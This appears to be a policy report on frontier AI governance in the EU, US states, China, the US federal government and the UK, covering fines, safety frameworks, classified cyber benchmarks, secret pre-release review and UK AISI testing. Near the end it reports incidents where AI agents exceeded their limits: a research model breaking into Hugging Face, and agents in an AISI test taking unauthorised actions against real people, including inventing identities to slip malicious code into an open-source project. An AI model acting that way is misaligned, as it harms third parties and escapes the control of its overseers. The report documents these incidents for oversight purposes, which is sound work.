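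Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the underlying rules, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. The Commission has to give the company a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

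How much the AI Office achieves with these powers will depend on its staff, since access to a model's weights is of little use without people who know how to work with them. The Code's chairs recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They pointed to UK AISI, which recruited experts from leading developers by hiring quickly and paying salaries that were unusually high for government.

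### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. Its best-known change postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain tools used in hiring or built into regulated products. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the start of the Commission's powers over those models.

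The more relevant change for frontier developers is that the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. It did so because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its conclusion. Developers can still use the Code to show that they comply, but following it is not conclusive proof.

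The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both. Previously, the model and the system had to come from the same provider, so a group could have avoided the Office's supervision by splitting them between two subsidiaries. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those used by law enforcement. The amended Act requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but does not specify a number of staff.

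### Publication duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate and how they use third parties to check both. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must, among other conditions, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

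When such a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider tested the model. Customers and journalists can ask the company about what it reports, but the law doesn't give evaluators a right to test its models.

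SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable: California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to follow it. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. If Larkfield raised its threshold from 50% to 60% and explained why, it would probably not break any rule. The law also gives developers a reason to remove numbers from their frameworks, because a vague commitment is harder to violate than a precise one. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, compared with up to 3% of turnover in Europe.

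The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

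The two states differ more on how quickly developers must report a safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Code's deadline depends on the kind of harm, for example two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

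Neither the California nor the New York law, as enacted, requires an outside audit. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required annual third-party audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both later laws rely instead on disclosure, which is cheaper and doesn't require AI auditors, a profession that hardly exists yet. But nobody outside the company has to confirm that what it publishes is true, although California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

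### China's numerical pass marks

Under measures in force since August 2023, a company in China must register a generative AI service before opening it to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company tests the service and files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which can run its own tests. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

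The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets out the basic security requirements. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that needs registration has good reason to follow it. The standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that quantified the requirements. TC260-003 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, plus two banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer.

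| Check in TC260-003 | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions from the main bank | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

In a minimum sample, a service needs at least 900 acceptable answers, at least 285 correct refusals and no more than 15 wrong refusals. The limit on wrong refusals is meant to prevent a model from scoring very well by refusing everything. The document also requires that reviewers judge at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 training data items acceptable.

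A developer knows before the test what counts as a pass, which is not true of Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds. But the figures are less exact than they look. The company builds its own question bank, so its score, like Larkfield's, depends on how hard the questions are. The score also depends on chance. A service that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would still pass on about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions, and a company that was free to draw new samples could try again.

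The content of the test also limits its use as a template for frontier safety. The 31 risks include threats to state power, discrimination, infringement of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A reader can recognise most of these in a single answer. It is harder to use a question bank to test whether a model could carry out a long network attack. A 90% pass mark would also make little sense for that risk, because a model that succeeded in one attempt out of ten could still do the damage.

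### How a formal standard is written

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. These bodies send experts, usually from companies, universities or public agencies, and the experts' employers pay for their time.

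A national body or another authorised group proposes a project. If enough countries support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft and the committee comments on it. The national bodies then vote on a fuller draft over 12 weeks, with one vote for each country. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If 30 participating countries vote and nine oppose the draft, it fails, even though 70% support it. The group revises the text in response to comments, and a final vote may follow. ISO generally schedules 18 to 36 months for a project.

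The best-known standard from these bodies is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, including who is responsible, how an organisation assesses risk and how it reviews its own work. A certifier can check a company against it, but it contains no threshold for a model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons. A certificate shows that an organisation has a process but provides very little information about any particular model.

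The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC share an AI committee, JTC 21. National bodies again send the experts and cast the votes, but larger countries' votes carry more weight. The committee can adopt ISO/IEC texts or write its own. After a public enquiry and any further vote, the Commission assesses a standard before listing it in the EU's *Official Journal*, which gives it the presumption of conformity. The committee's current work for the AI Act, which the Commission requested in 2023, concerns high-risk systems. The frontier duties in Article 55 still depend on the Code.

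Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write a draft, invite comments and publish a final version without a vote of national bodies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary and covers AI in general. AI 800-2, the document on benchmark tests mentioned earlier, came out as a draft in January 2026. It explains how to choose a benchmark that suits the purpose, run it and report the results. A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's score on a benchmark's questions from an estimate of how it would do on the wider set of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent. Neither document sets an acceptable level of danger, and the US government's threshold for cyber capabilities is classified.

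Voluntary standards can still gain legal weight. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so a developer that ignored a widely accepted method would at least have to explain why. Signatories of the European Code may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.

### Speed and the influence of industry

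The clearest evidence for critics who say standards are written too slowly comes from Europe. JTC 21 missed its original April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let some drafts skip the final vote. The European Parliament and Council later cited the delayed standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. For systems such as hiring tools, the start date moved 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

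A standard that took three years to write would also be a poor place to specify a particular hacking test, because any benchmark chosen at the start would probably be too easy for the models on sale at the end.

The claim does not hold for every kind of standard. Rules on recording the token limit, reporting uncertainty or keeping samples of a model's output do not go out of date each time a new model appears. Written rules also do not always need a formal committee. The European experts finished the Code in nine months, and NIST can publish a draft as soon as its staff have one ready. However, fewer countries agree to rules made in these faster ways, and the Code carries no presumption of conformity. It would be sensible to put rules on method, which change slowly, into formal standards and leave particular tests to a body that can revise them every few months.

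Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, examined JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. National bodies hold the votes, but the people who write a draft decide much of what those bodies later vote on. Companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, which few charities or universities can afford. European law gives groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses a place in the process, but they do not vote on the final standard.

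Companies can outnumber the other members of a standards committee without getting the text they want, and a committee without them would lack people who have built the systems in question. The risk that they shape a standard in their own favour is greatest where following it creates a presumption of conformity with the law, because the committee's technical choices then help decide who has complied. If Europe writes a harmonised standard for frontier models, the few developers with direct experience of testing them will be hard to leave out, and they will help set the requirements for their own models.

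## How the US government reviews models before release

The US government relies mostly on developers' consent to review frontier models before release. It has no law comparable to the one that lets the European Commission compel a developer to hand over a model for testing. Federal officials get access to unreleased models through developers' testing agreements with the Commerce Department and through a White House framework, which officials finished in August 2026 and have not published.

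### The testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing centre within the standards agency NIST. The centre is now called CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026.

The 2024 agreements gave the centre access to each company's major new models before and after release. They also covered joint research on how to test models and reduce their risks. The centre planned to suggest safety improvements to the developers. Later that year, its staff and their British counterparts tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports on both.

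The agreements do not give the government power over a release. They set no maximum score for a model, and they depend on the developer's continued cooperation. If Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, had signed one, CAISI's staff could have written their own hacking tasks for its model Heron and allowed it more tokens than Larkfield did. They might have told Larkfield that Heron solved 55% of the tasks, compared with the 40% Larkfield had reported. Larkfield could still have released Heron on 1 June as planned.

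The centre therefore has design authority over its own tests, but it has infrastructure authority only while the developer provides the model. Developers still have reasons to take part. They can benefit from the secret intelligence that government testers draw on, and finding a dangerous ability is less damaging before release than after.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration generally resisted rules that might slow the industry. The administration changed course in 2026, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, attributes the change to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help.

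Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review process. They had to consult NIST and several White House officials. The section does not mention CAISI, although it is the government's specialist centre for testing these models.

The process starts with a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its model's result without having been able to predict it. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be covered under the order's terms.

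The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. None of them has a veto. NIST helps design the process, but the director isn't required to consult it about the threshold. Developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets the definition, but the order doesn't say which official answers. Most commentators assume it is the NSA director.

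Once a model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts back from the date the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. Larkfield, for example, planned to give twelve organisations access to Heron on 18 May, two weeks before its general release on 1 June. Under the order, government access could begin on 18 April, 44 days before the public release.

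A May draft of the order allowed 90 days. Counting back from the same point, the government would have received Heron in mid-February. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day review could have left officials still examining one model when its successor was ready. Thirty days is easier for companies to accept and is long enough for several weeks of expert red teaming if officials have the staff and get a working model on the first day.

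In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government records, the non-profit Protect Democracy describes the 30 days as exclusive access for the government. The order does not use the word "exclusive". It requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders, but does not explicitly ban developers from showing the model to private evaluators or foreign governments during the same period. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished framework adds such a ban. The answer matters in practice for Britain because US officials have reportedly asked developers to withhold models from it.

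Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to "promote secure innovation" and to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The order does not set qualifications for partners, limit their number or specify how long their head start lasts. It gives rejected organisations no right of appeal, and under its general provisions it creates no rights enforceable in court.

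The order's section ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. On the day of the signing, the White House said in a statement quoted by PBS that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about how vaguely the order describes the NSA's decision.

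The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another provision preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to restrict two Anthropic models.

### Repairing systems before attackers get the model

The government wants early access partly so that defenders can repair their systems. Section 2 of the order, which covers these repairs, gave federal bodies 30 days to prioritise defending military, intelligence and civilian government networks. It also required CISA to make it easier for smaller institutions to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Larkfield passed over these organisations when it chose large banks and software companies.

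Section 2 also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. Many users of a model that is good at hacking can find the same flaw at once, and each might report it separately to an already overwhelmed software maker. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning, confirms that flaws are real, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute patches. If it works, when one trusted partner finds a flaw, everyone who uses the software gets a patch, which makes the partners' head start less unfair.

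The White House launched the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July and said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws. The White House did not name the participating companies or publish their terms. Companies that share information about threats rely on a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and a senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

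The remaining measures are smaller. Officials had to look for grant money for people developing AI tools that detect software flaws, and expand a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent them the draft and they submitted joint edits. Consulting the companies was sensible because the process depends on their cooperation, but it let them help edit rules that most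 of their competitors had not seen.

On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. The companies agreed to it. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people familiar with that briefing, who are cited in Nolan's Fortune article *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

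According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The second term could cover more than the cyber capabilities in the executive order, but outsiders can't tell. Officials from several agencies conduct the review together.

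Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Some observers think this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others argue that it could hurt developers of open models, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exclusion also means the review does not cover the models that worry US officials most, such as those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary US process could have done little about those anyway.

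Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are as close as possible to the version they will launch. This makes the tests more accurate, because a test of an early version can miss abilities that the model gains in later training. But it also means that reviewers find problems late, when the developer has announced a launch date and has little time to build new safeguards. Testing just before launch also doesn't address dangers during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI research model in July.

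Submitted models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff could not freely use their model during the review, which would be an unusual restriction on companies' internal use of models. But the order also required safeguards against insiders when the government has a model, so "employees" could mean government employees.

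### The records the government has withheld

CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That month more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release in a letter that Semafor obtained. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the campaign. The signatories to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets.

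On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued them. Officials soon produced 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

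On 30 October the government listed another 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The list is still informative because the government has to describe each record it withholds. The following summary comes from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post about the letter and list.

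| Withheld record | Pages | Official grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

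The framework is seven pages long. That leaves little room for precise definitions, testing procedures, security rules and criteria for partners, so officials probably decide a good deal case by case.

The messages also show that officials were approving trusted partners five weeks before the framework existed. This fits Protect Democracy's account of June, when Anthropic could at first restore access to its restricted model Mythos 5 only for entities the government had designated as trusted partners. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted.

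Officials wrote that they were withholding the partners' names because the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Apparently, a developer proposes some of its customers and the government approves them. A bank that already buys from OpenAI could easily get onto such a list. A water utility with no AI supplier would need somebody to think of it, or would have to rely on CISA's separate duty to help small institutions.

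The government pointed to only one record for the legal basis of the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the draft order of 24 May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government listed no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE.

The national security ground is harder to reconcile with what a White House official said in August. This exemption covers properly classified information, but when reporters asked why the framework was secret, the official conceded that it was unclassified and said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the text later, or it may contain classified passages. They say they cannot separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

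### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more to how the government reviews models than to the fact that it reviews them. The paper reads the order as having the director of the NSA both write the standard and decide which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, no qualified outsider could notice. The order's requirement to consult other officials does not solve this, because those officials work for the same administration and need not be experts in testing.

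Government testers could misjudge a model like Heron without anyone noticing. Suppose they allowed 2 million tokens per task, as Larkfield did, and concluded that Heron was below the threshold. Heron would not become a covered frontier model, so the 30 days of access would not apply and trusted partners would not get their early warning. Because the benchmark is classified, no outsider could point out that ten times as many tokens would have changed the result.

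The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private, non-profit laboratories that work for government sponsors under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The assessors would examine the evidence, and federal agencies would still make the final decision, as in the government's programme for approving cloud computing services.

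The proposal is practical because the laboratories could work with classified material and would not have to start from nothing. It would take more money and more time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. It would also do more to secure independence from developers than from the government. The federation sees the laboratories' existing work with the agencies that build the benchmark as an advantage, but a laboratory that relies on those agencies for its next contract may hesitate to tell them that their test is poor. Even so, the agencies would have to hear a second opinion before they decided.

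The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe what a partner does, without naming any organisation. For instance, they might admit any regional electricity network operator that can keep a model secure and has staff to repair the flaws it finds. Companies could then see whether they qualified, and rejected companies could ask which requirement they had failed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that large companies are eager to join but nobody outside the administration understands how the current programme works.

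### How much secrecy the review needs

There are good reasons to keep some tasks and thresholds secret. A benchmark loses its value if developers can train a model on its tasks, even by accident. A realistic hacking task may use an unpatched flaw, and publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers. A hostile government could also use a precise threshold to learn which abilities American officials can detect and which they consider serious.

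There are also reasons to keep the partners' names private. Each partner has access to a powerful model before it is public, so a spy or criminal with a list of partners would know whose accounts to steal. Developers also don't want competitors to see their customer lists, and they might submit fewer names if they expected the names to be published. In its letter of 30 October, the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

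These arguments are much weaker for the rules. An attacker gains little from knowing who decides, how long the review takes, what a partner must do to qualify or how a developer can challenge a result. Protect Democracy says it wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the process for granting access, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. Releasing the names poses the most obvious security problem, and publishing the criteria would meet much of the need without them.

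Secrecy about the rules also harms safety. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed investigations. Protect Democracy points out that other developers and evaluators can learn from those reports but can't tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure. They may repeat the government's work, or leave a gap because they assume officials have covered it.

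Critics differ on what is wrong with the arrangement. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, warns of favouritism by an administration that has punished AI companies before. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, fears "a de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

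That last charge goes further than the text of the order supports, since section 3 contains no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part. But the government also buys AI services, controls exports and decides which customers may be trusted partners, so a company that wants its goodwill has reasons to submit a model even if submission is voluntary. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't judge how much pressure it adds.

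### CAISSI's weakened position

The centre that signed the testing agreements has lost much of its independence. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It took its present name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

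The centre's leadership has changed even faster. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre hired a director in April 2026 and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Some accounts put the centre's budget at $10 million and others at $15 million. The lower figure is its annual allocation, according to ABC News, and is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year, including salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The experts who chaired the drafting of Europe's Code of Practice wanted 100 people for the EU's safety unit alone. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

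The centre has also stopped publishing its findings. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to halt public reports on advanced models for national security reasons. In August, members of Congress began asking about the change. The centre could instead have removed sensitive details that might help an attacker, such as those in a full report on a model's hacking ability. Outsiders could compare its published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with the developers' own claims, but they can no longer do this for new models.

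Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the science adviser. A Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

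Supporters of the move reasonably expect it to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The executive order left CAISI out of section 3, and a centre with an acting director and $10 million in funding would struggle to get the NSA's attention. If its leaders work beside the officials who run the review, those officials may at least read its results before a model is released.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the tests, and that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The reporting gives no example of officials altering a result. But the centre stopped publishing its reports at about the same time as it lost its distance from the White House. The combination is worse than either change alone, because outside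 experts can no longer look for signs of political influence in the published tests.

The changes also give one small office a great deal of control. Cairncross's office circulated the draft framework and received the customer lists from which trusted partners came. Cairncross reportedly stopped the centre's publications and now helps to run it. The federation's proposal for outside assessors concerns the NSA, but an assessor who checked only the benchmark would not review most of these decisions.

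Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, and colleagues from both parties have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would put federal oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Nolan quotes Trahan's argument that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The administration has moved in the other direction. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, without explaining how the government would check on them. In October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

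## Testing by the UK and other governments

UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, has more money than its American counterpart and publishes more of its findings, but it depends just as much on developers' consent. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to a voluntary scheme that would let AI safety institutes test new models before release, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*.

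The scheme is still voluntary. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) calls the institute a regulator, which is misleading because it can't demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's. The institute described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world when it was less than two years old.

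### How UK AISI tests a model

AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. In its early lessons, it suggested using training compute as a rough guide, but accepted that this could miss a risky model. It tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they affect people and society (through manipulation, for example), whether they can act without human oversight, and whether their safeguards are weak. It chose these areas because the possible harm is large, and it favours work where a government has special expertise and nobody else is already doing it.

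Automated tests come first. If they show a worrying jump over earlier models, specialists spend another week or two probing the model by hand. If that also raises concern, experts carry out full red teaming. This saves time, but a model that scores poorly on the automated tests for an accidental reason may never reach the specialists. AISI called it an open question how far automated tests can substitute for expert testing.

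To find out what a model can do at its best, testers may train it further on tasks like those in the test, connect it to software tools or bypass its safeguards. They keep practice tasks separate from scored ones, because mixing them would inflate the result. By 2026 they were also testing with some safety filters disabled and with open internet access, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Ordinary customers can't switch off a developer's filters, so the institute may need the company's help even to test a model already on sale.

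The developer gets feedback, such as which attacks defeated the safeguards and where the model complied with plainly harmful requests. The developer then decides what to fix.

AISI does not certify models as safe because it judged the science too new. Automated tests do not mirror real use, experts usually try each red-team scenario only once, and testers can't be sure they have found everything a determined attacker could get out of a model. AISI hoped eventually to set capability thresholds and define in advance which results would count as crossing them. Even then, the developer would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

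AISI's published results are most useful when few people can try the model. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated cyberattack, and it succeeded in almost three-quarters of attempts at tasks that no model had managed before April 2025. A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

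AISI also publishes a broader *Frontier AI Trends Report* and plans regular editions. The law firm CMS highlights the report's finding that 33% of UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

The institute has also had to report a failure of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a hacking test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions, some against real people and organisations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to get it approved. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

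Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the testers had not told the models to avoid the internet and could not say when the agents understood that their actions were real. Three weeks earlier, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. That kind of search probably could not have prevented the incident, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Removing safeguards to get more accurate results exposes government testers to some of the danger they are measuring.

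### The dispute over British access

The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology deal that set up joint work between their research and standards institutions, as the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes. Neither agreement secured British access for long, because in June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that the president would turn down a British request over the restrictions.

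The autumn dispute began over Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing before release, although comparable US organisations had. According to The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

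On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and President Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the models launched that week.

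The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. An official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first major model the British had missed, so if the official was right, either the policy had previously left them enough time to do their own tests or nobody had enforced it.

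On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's account that UK AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

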